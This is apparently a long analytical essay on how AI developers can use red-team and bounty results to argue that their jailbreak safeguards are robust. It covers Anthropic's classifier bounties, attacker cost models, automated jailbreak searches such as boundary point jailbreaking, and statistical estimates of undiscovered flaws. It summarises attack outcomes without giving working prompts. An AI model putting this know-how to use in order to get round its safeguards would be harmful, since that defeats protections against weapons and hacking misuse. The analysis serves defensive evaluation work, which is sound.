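Anthropic's earlier tests of Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters it trains on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, included one in which the safeguards failed. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which 405 people were invited to attack a prototype and 183 actively participated. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

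Sharma and colleagues estimated the hours from usage logs, calibrated against participants' own reports, and acknowledge that this may overstate the effort. Their mean estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. That interval puts the bound between 0.4 and 0.9 breaks per 1,000 hours, assuming a constant rate. The result also comes from a prototype that was too strict to sell, since it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

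The count of zero depends on two decisions. One was to exclude a report that had seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, because the researchers traced it to a programming error and their paper was about the classifiers. The error let through up to 128 tokens after a filter had flagged the reply. A safety case covers the whole deployed system, and the user receives the harmful text whichever part of it fails. Including the report raises the bound at the mean estimate from 0.6 to 1.0 per 1,000 hours.

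The other decision was to require answers to all ten questions. Nine reports answered more than six at the half-detail standard. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) later defined a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on a majority of questions, and the nine reports might have counted under that definition. Sharma and colleagues think many of the answers in these reports were less useful than their scores suggest, because participants had learned to exploit the scoring.

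In February 2025, Anthropic opened another version to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours and that one of them found a universal jailbreak.

The natural estimate is one break per 3,700 hours, but a rate estimated from a single break is very uncertain. The chance of seeing one or more breaks would have been 2.5% if the expected number were 0.025, and the chance of seeing one or none would have been 2.5% if it were 5.57. Dividing 3,700 hours by these two numbers gives a 95% interval for the mean time to a break of about 660 to 146,000 hours, a 220-fold range.

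The interval also depends on which jailbreaks and which hours are counted. Four participants answered all eight questions, but Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks only borderline universal and two not universal. It also counted only the hours of people who had passed at least one question, while all 13,960 users together spent more than 10,000 hours.

| Breaks counted | Hours counted | 95% interval for the mean hours per break |
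|---|---|---|
| 1 (universal only) | 3,700 | 660 to 146,000 |
| 2 (with the borderline case) | 3,700 | 510 to 15,300 |
| 4 (everyone who answered all eight) | 3,700 | 360 to 3,400 |
| 1 (universal only) | 10,000 | 1,800 to 395,000 |

Disputes over what counts as a jailbreak have continued. Kovacs, a journalist at SecurityWeek, reported that when a researcher shared examples of an apparent Fable 5 jailbreak, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only public information. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported finding no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak, which is different from a universal jailbreak. In June 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that the industry had no agreed way to rate how severe a jailbreak is.

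### Why the rate is not constant

The constant-rate model fits the public test badly. All four participants who answered every question did so on the last two of the seven days. If each success had been equally likely to fall on any day, all four would fall on those two days in only about one test in 150. Anthropic had announced cash prizes on the third day, which may have drawn more effort towards the end. Even if half the hours fell in those two days, the chance would be one in 16.

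A more likely explanation is that a break takes one person many hours of work. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that each of the four spent at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. The 339 participants averaged 11 hours, so most of them stopped well short of the hours that any success took. A total of 1,000 hours is therefore a serious test if it comes from twenty testers who spend 50 hours each, but not if it comes from a hundred who spend 10 hours each.

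If testers learn as they go, the rate of breaks rises with time. If it rises in proportion to the hours already spent, bounding the chance of a break in the next *H* hours at 5% takes about 117*H* hours of testing without a break, twice as many as with a constant rate. The rate can also fall, as when testers run out of ideas. The constant-rate bound is then too pessimistic about those testers, but it could still be too optimistic about newcomers with different ideas.

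Differences in skill can make a long record without a break nearly worthless. If novices with no chance of success contribute 990 of 1,000 hours of testing, and an expert who breaks such systems about once every 50 hours contributes the other ten, the expected number of breaks is 0.2 and the record will be clean 82% of the time. Applied to that clean record, the rule of three would give a mean time to a break of at least 330 hours, although the expert needs only about 50 on average.

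Something similar happened when Cunningham and colleagues ran a bounty on a later Anthropic system, in a version with two stages of classifiers. Participants sent 569,000 queries without finding a single jailbreak that got answers to all the questions in nearly as much detail as an unguarded model would give. Experts working outside the bounty then found universal jailbreaks for the same system, using substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty's null result, though accurate for its participants, was therefore a wrong forecast of what experts could do.

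Professional testers often find jailbreaks much faster than the bounty totals suggest. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose roughly 40-fold between generations of models, from minutes to several hours. That is still far less than the thousands of hours in the bounty totals, though the systems and the definition of success may differ.

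Pay affects who takes part and how long they stay. Anthropic's safeguards report points out that a top prize of $26,000 for 50 hours of work comes to $520 an hour, but only someone certain to succeed can expect that rate. In the public test, participants spent 3,700 hours to find one universal jailbreak, so the same prize would come to $7 per hour of everyone's effort. The $55,000 Anthropic actually awarded comes to about $15 an hour, and the $95,000 it paid in the earlier test to about $20. A skilled tester who has other work available has good reason to decline or stop early. When the private Fable 5 contest proved difficult, Anthropic continued it with hourly pay, partly to keep participants engaged.

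Low prizes can also hide a break that has already occurred, because someone who finds a jailbreak may keep it for personal use or sell it to a higher bidder instead of reporting it to the developer. Anthropic planned to monitor for signs that jailbreaks were worth more than its bounties.

Contests discourage sharing as well, since the first person to succeed may take the prize. Suppose a jailbreak needs two separate ideas, each of which occurs to one tester in 50. If 100 testers work alone, the chance that at least one of them has both ideas is about 4%. If they pool what they know, the chance that the group has both is about 75%. People who trade jailbreaks online may behave more like the pooled group.

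### Making a clean record stronger evidence

Developers can compensate for some of these problems by giving testers advantages that attackers lack. Sharma and colleagues described the system's design to participants and told them which of their answers had passed. In the public test, an automatic grader gave immediate feedback, and Anthropic didn't patch the system during the week. A real attacker would have to judge each answer without help, while the developer looked for ways to stop the attack. Testers with these advantages can achieve more in an hour than an attacker can, though nobody has measured how much more. The limits in the Fable 5 contests put testers at a disadvantage, since a real attacker might be able to automate attempts or start again from an earlier point.

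A record of testing without a break is stronger evidence if the same testers have broken similar systems. Using broadly the same test, Cunningham and colleagues' participants found four universal jailbreaks in an older system after an average of 27 hours, one in its replacement after 100 hours, and none in the final version in over 1,700 hours. The earlier successes show that this kind of testing can find universal jailbreaks, which makes the last result more informative.

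Comparing the rates is less persuasive. The researchers counted jailbreaks that answered more than five of the eight questions, and found 13 in 695,000 queries to the older system and 2 in 226,000 to its replacement. The replacement's rate is less than half the older system's, but with so few jailbreaks, two equally weak systems would show a gap at least this large in the same direction about a quarter of the time by chance.

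An automated attacker makes such comparisons easier because it doesn't get tired or lose interest. Anthropic built one from a version of Claude without refusal training and ran it on a set of short hacking tasks. It got Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of them, Opus 4.8 with its ordinary safeguards 57%, and Fable 5 5%. This is good evidence that Fable 5 resists that attacker better than the other two do, but people can still succeed where a program fails, as the contest run by Nasr and colleagues showed.

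Software engineers can also estimate how much a search would have missed by planting faults and counting how many the testers find. A developer could add 20 weaknesses to a test copy of its safeguards without telling the red team. If the testers find 16, they detect about 80% of weaknesses like these. If they then find no real ones, the odds that such a weakness exists fall by a factor of five, so a 50% probability falls to about 17%. With only 20 planted weaknesses, the true detection rate could be as low as 60%, in which case the odds would fall by a factor of only 2.5.

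The estimate applies to weaknesses that resemble the planted ones, and a developer can plant only what it has thought of. The programming error in the 2025 test acted as an unplanned example of the method. Anthropic had not known about it, and at least one participant submitted a report that benefited from it.

The developer should also decide in advance when the test will end. Anthropic had set the public test at seven days and reported the results from all seven. If it had stopped after five, it would have announced that nobody had gotten the model to answer all eight questions.

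Repeated testing can produce a long run without a break by chance. Suppose a developer tests until someone breaks the system, patches it, restarts the count, and continues until it reaches 1,000 hours without a break. If the patches achieve nothing and the true rate stays at 3 breaks per 1,000 hours, each run has a 5% chance of reaching the target, and the chance of reaching it within 14 runs is 51%. A developer that patches every day accumulates few hours on any single version, so it has to justify counting hours from earlier versions towards the current one. Readers can allow for both problems only if the developer publishes every run, including those that ended in a break, with the version tested and the hours each tester spent.

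## What it costs to break a safeguard

A developer can concede that someone will break its safeguards and claim that doing so takes a lot of work. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI accepts that universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model and says it wants attackers to need considerable time and effort to find one.

A claim about the resources an attacker needs is harder to refute than a claim of complete resistance. One jailbreak disproves "nobody can break this system", but it disproves "a skilled attacker needs about 40 hours" only if someone found it much faster. The estimate is also easy to compare with a threat model. For example, a developer worried about novices who give up after a weekend can check whether 40 hours is longer than they would spend. But an attack takes several kinds of resources, so the comparison works only if both figures measure the same one.

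### Four costs

Published figures often merge four costs:

- finding a jailbreak that nobody has shared
- learning of one that someone else found, and getting it to work
- using it, which takes time and fees for each request
- being caught, which can mean losing accounts, replacing them and risking prosecution

Suppose an attacker wants answers to *n* requests. Finding a jailbreak costs *F* and learning one costs *L*. Each request costs *u* and carries a probability *q* that the developer catches the attacker, which costs *C*. The expected total is

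cost = min(*F*, *L*) + *n*(*u* + *qC*).

The formula takes the smaller of *F* and *L* because an attacker who can get a jailbreak from someone else has no reason to invent one. For example, suppose finding a jailbreak takes 40 hours, learning one takes one hour, and each of 100 requests takes six minutes. Each request also has a 2% chance of losing the attacker an account, which takes five hours to replace.

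| | Attacker who has to find a jailbreak | Attacker who can copy one |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 60 hours | 21 hours |
| Finding takes twice as long | 100 hours | 21 hours |
| Detection is five times as likely | 100 hours | 61 hours |

Both improvements look equally good against an attacker who works alone, but only better detection slows down one who copies. Red teams that time how long it takes to find a jailbreak are measuring *F*, so their results are little evidence about attackers who copy.

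How much being caught sets an attacker back also depends on how the developer responds. OpenAI sends accounts that exceed its risk thresholds to a deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. It may then block more of an account's requests or ban the account. If the developer also patches the jailbreak, the attacker has to find or learn another one, so *C* includes a new *F* or *L*.

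Anthropic's draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks used for hacking has four scores, two of which cover different difficulties an attacker faces. Discoverability reflects how easily an attacker can obtain the technique, and ease of weaponization reflects how much effort and skill it takes to turn it into a working attack once they have it. The other two scores concern what the attacker gains. A jailbreak that took months of specialist work scores zero for discoverability while it stays private and gets the full score once it is public, so it can become more severe without any change to the model. The scale has no score for the risk of being caught.

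### Times to a universal jailbreak

The best-known measurements of the effort involved come from the UK AI Security Institute, whose staff pose as attackers. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), an expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one leading system and more than seven hours for another released six months later. Both attacks targeted biological misuse and succeeded on 98% and 89% of requests, respectively. The institute's 40-fold figure comes from these two times.

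That ratio compares the time needed to learn an existing attack with the time needed to find a new one. The testers spent 10 minutes finding and applying an already public vulnerability on the first system, and seven hours developing a new attack on the second. Someone who received the finished attack might need only minutes to use it. The result is still evidence of progress, because the testers would presumably have used a public jailbreak on the second system if one had worked.

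The institute's other comparisons show how much a single time can leave out:

| Comparison | Faster | Slower |
|---|---|---|
| Two developers' recent models, biological requests | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| One model, other harmful requests against biological ones | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
| An open-weight model against a well-defended closed one | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

A developer who quotes "five hours" for the model in the second row is therefore giving the time for its most heavily defended subject. For other harmful requests, breaking the same model's safeguards took 10 minutes.

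In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Davies, who leads the testing, calls time to jailbreak "a pretty rough metric" and attributes the improvement mainly to targeted investment by developers. In data from a public attack contest, differences in general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. So a developer can't assume its next model will be harder to break just because it is more capable.

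The times also depend on unusually skilled testers. When the institute tested OpenAI's biological safeguards, OpenAI worked with a team that had expertise in both attacking AI systems and biosecurity. OpenAI gave the team non-public prototypes and access to the reasoning of its safety monitors, and switched off some safeguards and enforcement so the team could probe individual parts. These advantages make the measured time shorter than an outside expert's would be. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack.

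OpenAI reports that in 2026 the institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking tasks in every round of testing on GPT-5.6, often within hours. The testers again had access that real attackers wouldn't have. OpenAI mitigated the specific jailbreaks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

OpenAI had also used more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. With the best one, the model initially solved 10% of a set of hacking tasks while the safeguards were running, but it solved none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. At an assumed price of $1 per processor hour, the searches would have cost more than $700,000. Breaking the safeguards could cost less, since human experts with inside knowledge found other universal jailbreaks in hours.

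Outside testers have reported longer times for Anthropic's recent safeguards. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, found a jailbreak that got Claude Opus 4.8, running safeguards very similar to Fable 5's, to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. According to Anthropic, Trajectory Labs had developed the jailbreak against an earlier version and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version. Anthropic also reports that Trajectory Labs later spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 without finding a universal jailbreak. In four sessions, however, its testers obtained a working exploit with help from a second, less capable model. None of these results extends the series from 10 minutes to seven hours, because the tasks, the testers' access and the definition of success all differ.

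### Which cost a threshold should count

The AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that an automated attack, which the institute announced in February 2026, produced universal jailbreaks of leading Anthropic and OpenAI safeguards. The queries cost about $330 for Anthropic and $210 for OpenAI. The attack followed months of research and used accounts exempt from bans.

Suppose a developer had promised that a universal jailbreak would cost at least $10,000. The queries cost at most a thirtieth of that, so the safeguards missed the threshold if only query spending counts. They probably met it if the research counts too, since three months' work by a specialist paid $15,000 a month costs $45,000.

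A researcher at a leading company took several weeks to reproduce the attack, even with the institute's help. Three weeks at the same salary cost about $10,000, so by this measure the safeguards would roughly meet the threshold. The institute has withheld some details and released no code, which helps keep the cost of learning the attack high.

Account bans could add more to an attacker's costs than the queries do. The $330 attack used about 660,000 queries. If a developer banned each account after 1,000 queries and each replacement cost the attacker $20, new accounts would cost about $13,200, or 40 times as much as the queries. The salary and account figures are assumptions, but they show that the same attack can fall above or below a cost threshold if the threshold doesn't specify which costs to include.

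A safety case should count the time, money and risk involved in the easiest route open to the people in its threat model. If those people are novices who can't invent or reproduce such an attack, the $330 figure doesn't apply to them. Once someone publishes usable code, anyone who can run it can skip the months of research. What remains is the time and money needed to learn and use the attack, and the risk of being caught.

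Developers can also make jailbreaking take more effort to learn by building measures against a particular attack, as both companies did with this one. Trajectory Labs later spent roughly five days trying the technique on safeguards like Fable 5's and found no universal jailbreak, although it had some success with single questions. The earlier reproduction took several weeks, so this result doesn't show that the measures would stop a more patient attacker.

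### How cryptographers justify a cost

Cryptographers also accept that an attacker with unlimited resources could break most of their systems. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Claude Shannon defined a cipher's "work characteristic", the average work an attacker needs to do to recover the key. He suggested designing ciphers so that breaking one requires solving a problem known to be laborious.

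RSA, an encryption method published in 1978, relies on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of a large number. In 2020, researchers factored a 250-digit number, which took the equivalent of about 2,700 years on one processor core. Factoring the 617-digit numbers in common use would take billions of times as much work, by the standard formula for the best known method. A user can therefore choose a key length and state how much computation an attack would take, assuming that nobody finds a better method.

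That assumption is unproven, but people trust it because many mathematicians have spent decades on the same precisely stated problem and published how much work their best methods need. A red team's figure of 40 hours has much less support. It measures how long particular people took to find a jailbreak with the ideas they had, and someone with a better idea might need one hour.

Research on attacking AI systems hasn't produced a comparable hard problem. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that progress has been slow even on toy problems, such as making a model resist very small changes to its input, and that language models have made the situation worse. The talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* describes an image classifier with a defence published at a top security conference. Its accuracy was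 92% on normal images but fell to 5% after a change of one character. The defence had seemed hard to break only because its designers had tested it with the wrong attack.

One recent result comes closer to the cryptographers' approach. MBZUAI's *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* explains a lower bound derived by Masahiro Kaneko and Tim Baldwin, two researchers at that university. To reduce an attack's error rate to ε, an attacker needs at least

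log(1/ε) / *I* queries,

where *I* is the information that each response reveals about what the attacker is looking for. They also tested the relationship on seven models with three families of attacks.

If a filter reveals only whether it blocked a request, and it blocks 999 out of 1,000 attempts, each response carries at most 0.0114 bits of information. An error rate of 1% requires log₂(100), or 6.64 bits, so the attacker needs at least 580 queries. At a twentieth of a cent per query, the price implied by the $330 attack, those queries would cost about 30 cents. This is a lower bound, and the $330 attack needed over 1,000 times as many queries. But a developer can't base a safety case on a guaranteed minimum cost of 30 cents, and nobody has proved a bound for deployed safeguards anywhere near as high as those cryptographers rely on.

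### Bounties as prices

A developer who has no hard problem from which to calculate the cost of a break can try to observe its price instead. In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (2002), Stuart Schechter proposed measuring a computer system's strength by the cost of breaking it, and using a market for vulnerabilities to discover that cost. If a company offers $50,000 for a break and nobody claims it, people who could find one may want more. If someone accepts, the company knows that at least one person would sell at that price.

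An unclaimed offer is strong evidence that a safeguard is expensive to break only if skilled people know about the offer, trust the company to pay and have no better buyer. The rules must also permit the methods that real attackers would use. Anthropic's account of its private Fable 5 contest, in which nobody succeeded, doesn't give the size of the prize, so readers can't use the result to estimate a minimum price for a jailbreak.

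A paid bounty is easier to interpret, though it still allows several answers. At an assumed wage of $100 an hour, the cost of the one universal jailbreak from Anthropic's 2025 public test could be any of these:

- $5,000, for 50 hours of a successful participant's time
- $55,000, which is what Anthropic paid out in total
- $370,000, for the 3,700 hours that participants spent on the test

The $5,000 figure applies to an attacker who already knows how to succeed. A buyer who doesn't know which tester will succeed has to recruit many, directly or with a prize, and $55,000 was enough to do that once. The participants supplied far more labour than $55,000 would have bought at $100 an hour, perhaps because they enjoyed the challenge or overestimated their chances. An attacker recruiting people for a crime couldn't count on the same enthusiasm.

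Prices also reflect demand. In 2015, Zerodium, which buys software exploits and sells them to governments, offered $1 million for a way to take over an iPhone remotely. It could offer that much because its customers valued the access highly, whatever the labour cost. A jailbreak could likewise become expensive because criminals want it, even if it is easy to find.

### How costs change after the test

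Once someone publishes a jailbreak, other people can learn it instead of having to find one themselves, and selling a jailbreak can have a similar effect. If an expert spends $50,000 on a jailbreak and sells it to 100 people for $500 each, the expert breaks even and each buyer pays 1% of the cost that a red team would have measured. But selling a jailbreak widely also makes it more likely that the developer gets a copy and patches it, so the jailbreaks that last longest are probably those that only a few people have.

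Cheaper AI labour could lower the cost of breaking a safeguard even if attackers share nothing with each other. Anthropic's automated attacker, a version of Claude without refusal training, can call the target model up to 400 times per attempt and return to an earlier point when it is blocked. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1, it ran the attacker eight times on each model and found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5.

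Outsiders could build a similar program from an open-weight model. The UK institute says people can remove such a model's refusals cheaply. Once a program like this can do what took an expert 40 hours, a claim in expert hours no longer describes what an attacker needs. The developer would have to restate the claim in computing time, which may get cheaper every year.

Open-weight models also limit how long a claim about the cost of a jailbreak matters. An attacker who can download an equally capable model doesn't need to jailbreak a closed one. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The high cost of jailbreaking a closed model may therefore deter attackers for less than a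 year before they can use an open-weight one instead. The institute argues that even a delay is useful because it gives defenders time to prepare.

New safeguards can force attackers to repeat their work, as when Trajectory Labs needed five days to adapt its Firefox jailbreak. But Davies has found that every time defenders make progress, attackers develop more sophisticated methods, and he expects this to continue. A claim about what it takes to break a safeguard should therefore include the date of the test and the date by which the developer will repeat it.

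### When delay is enough

In its statement on the government order over Fable 5, Anthropic says it aimed to make universal jailbreaks "very expensive to produce" and to detect and shut down successful attacks quickly. It keeps customer data for 30 days, partly to study and respond to jailbreaks.

Winn Schwartau described an older version of this strategy for computer security in *Time Based Security* (1999). He argued that a system is secure if its protection lasts longer (*P*) than the time it takes to detect an attack (*D*) and respond (*R*), or *P* > *D* + *R*. Anthropic expected Fable 5's safeguards to last several days, which is an estimate of *P*. If *P* is three days, the company could take one day to detect the attack and another to stop it.

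Critics think a few days is far too little. Nasr and colleagues dismiss defences that a cluster of processors can beat in a day. Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks, quoted in SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*, described safeguards like Fable 5's as "speed bumps rather than barricades". He thought they would slow attackers but were unlikely to stop those with the time, resources and motivation to keep trying.

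Anthropic's strategy makes sense against a lone attacker who needs help over a long period, such as a novice planning an extended cyberattack. If each request has a 2% chance of exposing the attacker, the chance of making 100 requests undetected is 13%. Developing a new jailbreak on the company's own service can also attract attention, because it may require thousands of blocked requests.

The critics are right that several days of expert labour is a trivial expense for a well-funded group. A state agency, for example, can employ specialists for months and spread their work over many accounts. The critics are also right that the developer can't detect attempts by an attacker who practises on a copy of the safeguards running on someone else's computer.

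Delay also gives little protection when a short exchange is enough to cause harm. At the same 2% risk of detection per request, an attacker has an 82% chance of making ten requests undetected. The developer may find the exchange later in stored data and ban the account, but it can't take back dangerous instructions the attacker has already read. Someone who buys a finished jailbreak also avoids the risk of being detected while developing it, so for that person *P* may be minutes. To rely on delay in a safety case, a developer has to measure how quickly it detects and stops people using a working jailbreak, as well as how long experts take to find one.

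## Attacks nobody has tried yet, and evidence from live use

Clean testing hours and the price of a jailbreak both measure resistance to methods that somebody has tried. A safety case also has to hold against attack classes (families of attacks that share an underlying idea) that appear after the tests. Statisticians have ways to estimate what a search has missed, and software testers already use several of them.

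### The chance that the next report is new

Suppose a developer has sorted 200 jailbreak reports into classes, and 12 of the reports are each the only one in their class. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next report belongs to a new class is 12/200, or 6%.

To see why, suppose we pick one of the 200 reports at random and treat it as the last to arrive. The chance that none of the other 199 belongs to its class is 12 in 200, and the next report has almost the same chance of belonging to a class not yet seen. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method while breaking German naval ciphers in the Second World War.

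The estimate is uncertain when reports are few. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee that McAllester and Ortiz proved in 2003. With probability at least 1 − γ, the estimate from *N* reports differs from the true chance by no more than

1/*N* + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ)/*N*).

With 200 reports and γ = 5%, this margin is about 36 percentage points, so the guarantee only rules out a true chance above 42%. The guarantee is loose because it holds for every possible mix of classes. With 2,000 reports and the same share of one-off classes, the limit would be about 17%.

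The reports must also include duplicates. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies the estimate to software releases and warns that it needs a record of real encounters rather than a list with one entry per bug. If a bounty programme keeps only the first report of each jailbreak, every class has one report and the estimate is 100%. The figure that the paper calls an upper bound is one only on average. In the paper's simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 25 reports, it was at least as high as the true value 53% of the time.

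The estimate also depends on what counts as a class. If the developer merges the 12 one-off classes into broader ones until only three remain, the estimate falls from 6% to 1.5% without any change to the system. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) suggests the more practical rule that a failure is new if the existing fixes would not have prevented it.

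Li and colleagues also calculate an upper bound that remains valid however often the tester checks it. Without such a bound, a tester who checks the estimate after every session and stops at the first low value will tend to stop when the estimate is too low by chance. They tried the method on about 5,000 recorded sessions of AI coding agents, with failures grouped into 538 types. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to show with 95% confidence that the chance of a new type of failure in the next session was below 10%. Using an AI judge for most of the labels reduced the number of trusted labels needed to 896 but raised the number of sessions to 8,943. A safety case about rare, catastrophic requests would need an upper bound far below 10%.

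### What software testers learned from it

Software testers use the same estimate for fuzzing, which feeds a program random inputs to try to make it crash. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, ran a fuzzer on an image-processing library for a week. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, it had found no crash, but 447 execution paths had occurred only once. Dividing 447 by 63.6 million gives a chance of about 7 in a million that the next input takes a new path. Any undiscovered crash would lie on a new path, so the same figure estimates an upper limit on the chance that the next input exposes one, called the residual risk. After 24 hours, the estimate had fallen to 0.8 in a million.

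Böhme notes that every such claim holds only for inputs this fuzzer could generate. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that, for security, the estimate therefore covers only attackers who have similar or fewer resources and use a similar or less efficient fuzzer.

Modern fuzzers concentrate on inputs that resemble earlier discoveries, so their chance of finding a particular error rises during the run. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that the standard estimators then substantially understate the remaining risk, and that an engineer might need a run orders of magnitude longer to reach the level of safety they appear to show. Red teamers also learn from their attempts, so estimates based on their results are likely to understate the risk too.

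The estimate can also be far too high. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) give an example in which a single run enters a rarely visited part of a program and touches about a thousand new pieces of code. Counting each piece separately gives an estimate of about ten new pieces per run, although only 3% of runs contain anything seen just once. They recommend counting runs instead. Likewise, a developer who receives a jailbreak report that combines five new tricks should count it as one new report.

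### Estimating what is left from an overlap

Capture–recapture estimates how many flaws remain undiscovered, rather than how likely the next report is to be new. Biologists use it to count animals. They catch and tag some, release them, and later check what share of a second catch has tags. For flaws, the findings of two red teams can serve as the two catches.

Suppose team A finds 20 flaws and team B finds 15, of which 10 are also on team A's list. Team B found half of team A's flaws, so it presumably found about half of all flaws, which puts the total at 30. In general,

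total = (flaws found by A × flaws found by B) / flaws found by both.

The two teams found 25 different flaws between them, so about five remain undiscovered. The same reasoning applies when a developer plants weaknesses in a test copy, but here one team's discoveries take the place of the planted weaknesses, so the developer doesn't have to invent any.

According to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, software inspectors have had the method since 1992. It is also used in crowdtesting, in which a company pays many outsiders to look for bugs. In an example from *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018), six batches of reports contained 12 different bugs, and a more elaborate version of the formula predicted 24 in total.

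The two searches have to be independent, as *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains. Two red teams that read the same papers and forums will find the same flaws, which inflates the overlap and makes the estimate of remaining flaws too low. The system also has to stay the same between searches. If the developer patches everything team A found before team B starts, the overlap is zero and the formula gives no answer. Estimates are also unreliable when there are few searchers. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* reports that with fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough and the underestimates were substantial.

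Even many independent teams will miss flaws that none of them has the means to find. If the system in the example had another 100 flaws that needed an idea neither team had, the three numbers in the formula would be the same, and the estimate would still be five remaining flaws.

### When somebody has a new idea

Good–Turing and capture–recapture both assume that future attacks come from the same source as past ones. Li and colleagues can relax this assumption if the tester knows how future attacks differ from past ones. For example, a task that is twice as common in real use as in the tests counts double. But reweighting can't correct for a kind of attack that never occurred in the tests. Li and colleagues call the general problem, in which the failure rate may change arbitrarily from one trial to the next, "hopeless", because past trials then contain no information about future ones.

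Their guarantee depends on the assumption that the chance of meeting something new can only fall as testers see more, but a research advance raises that chance. Suppose none of a developer's first 200 reports used a certain technique because nobody had thought of it. Then a team publishes it, and a fifth of the next 200 reports use it. The 6% estimate may have been accurate for the first period but would have been a poor forecast for the second.

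This has happened repeatedly after researchers reported a strong defence:

- February 2018: attacks on obfuscated gradients, which defeated several defences for image classifiers that a leading conference had just accepted.
- April 2024: simple adaptive attacks, two months after the HarmBench team presented a training method that it said greatly improved robustness to a wide range of attacks.
- December 2024: best-of-*N* jailbreaking, six months after the designers of a defence called circuit breakers reported that it withstood powerful unseen attacks.
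- February 2026: boundary point jailbreaking, a year after Anthropic reported thousands of hours of red teaming on its prototype classifiers without a universal jailbreak.

These cases are on the list because the defences failed, so they can't be used to estimate how often strong defences fail. They still show that such failures are common enough for a safety case to need a plan for them.

A developer can simulate a new class of attack by training its safeguards without one known class and then testing them on it. Anthropic cites such experiments in its 2025 safeguards report as a reason to expect that defending against one category will help against entirely new ones. These tests are the most direct evidence available on that question, but people had already thought of the held-out class, and a future class may resemble the known ones less than they resemble each other.

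### Doubt that clean tests cannot remove

An assessor can also state the doubt about unknown flaws as a probability and ask what testing does to it. Suppose that before any tests, an assessor believes:

- 70%: the system has no serious flaw.
- 25%: it has a flaw that the red team's methods would eventually find.
- 5%: it has a flaw that those methods could never find.

If unlimited testing finds no flaw, the assessor can rule out the second possibility. That result was equally likely under the first and third, so their probabilities stay in the ratio 70 to 5. Overall confidence in the system rises from 70% to 93%, but the probability of an unfindable flaw also rises slightly, from 5% to 6.7% (5/75).

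Kaur makes the same point about benchmarks. No matter how large a benchmark is, a clean result is almost as likely if some untried attack would work as if none would.

Assessors can rarely justify a complete set of probabilities. Conservative Bayesian inference, which safety engineers developed for software such as nuclear protection systems, requires only the probabilities an assessor can defend. Its result is the worst that any set of beliefs consistent with those probabilities would produce.

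Suppose the only belief an assessor can defend is 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most *b*. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) defines the worst-case confidence in such a claim after *n* clean tests. The worst case here puts the 95% exactly at *b* and the other 5% at a rate *b*′ only slightly higher. The confidence after *n* clean tests is then

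0.95(1 − *b*)^*n* / [0.95(1 − *b*)^*n* + 0.05(1 − *b*′)^*n*].

As *b*′ approaches *b*, the two powers become equal and cancel, so the guaranteed confidence stays at 95% for any number of clean tests *n*.

An assessor who can defend more prior beliefs about a system's failure rate needs less testing to support the same claim. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, consider a claim that software has a 99% chance of handling its next 46 requests without failure. With a prior that treats every failure rate as equally plausible, supporting the claim takes 4,602 requests without a failure. If the assessor states only how likely the rate is to fall in each of three ranges, it can take 46,861.

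The difference between the priors also matters after a jailbreak succeeds. A developer that patches the jailbreak may want to restart the count, but Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work showing that it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume the fix changed nothing. One failure then raises the required total to 9,229 requests under the ordinary prior and 52,320 under the conservative one. With some other choices of the ranges, no number of failure-free requests after a single failure is enough.

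Salako and Muhammad accept the objection that nobody holds the worst-case beliefs. They say these beliefs only show which unfavourable conclusions the evidence hasn't ruled out. A developer who finds the result too pessimistic needs a defensible reason to expect few unknown flaws, and more tests of the same kind don't provide one.

### What developers can see after release

Live use brings in people and methods that no test included. A developer can learn about them from bounty reports, messages from outside researchers, its own monitoring and investigations of misuse.

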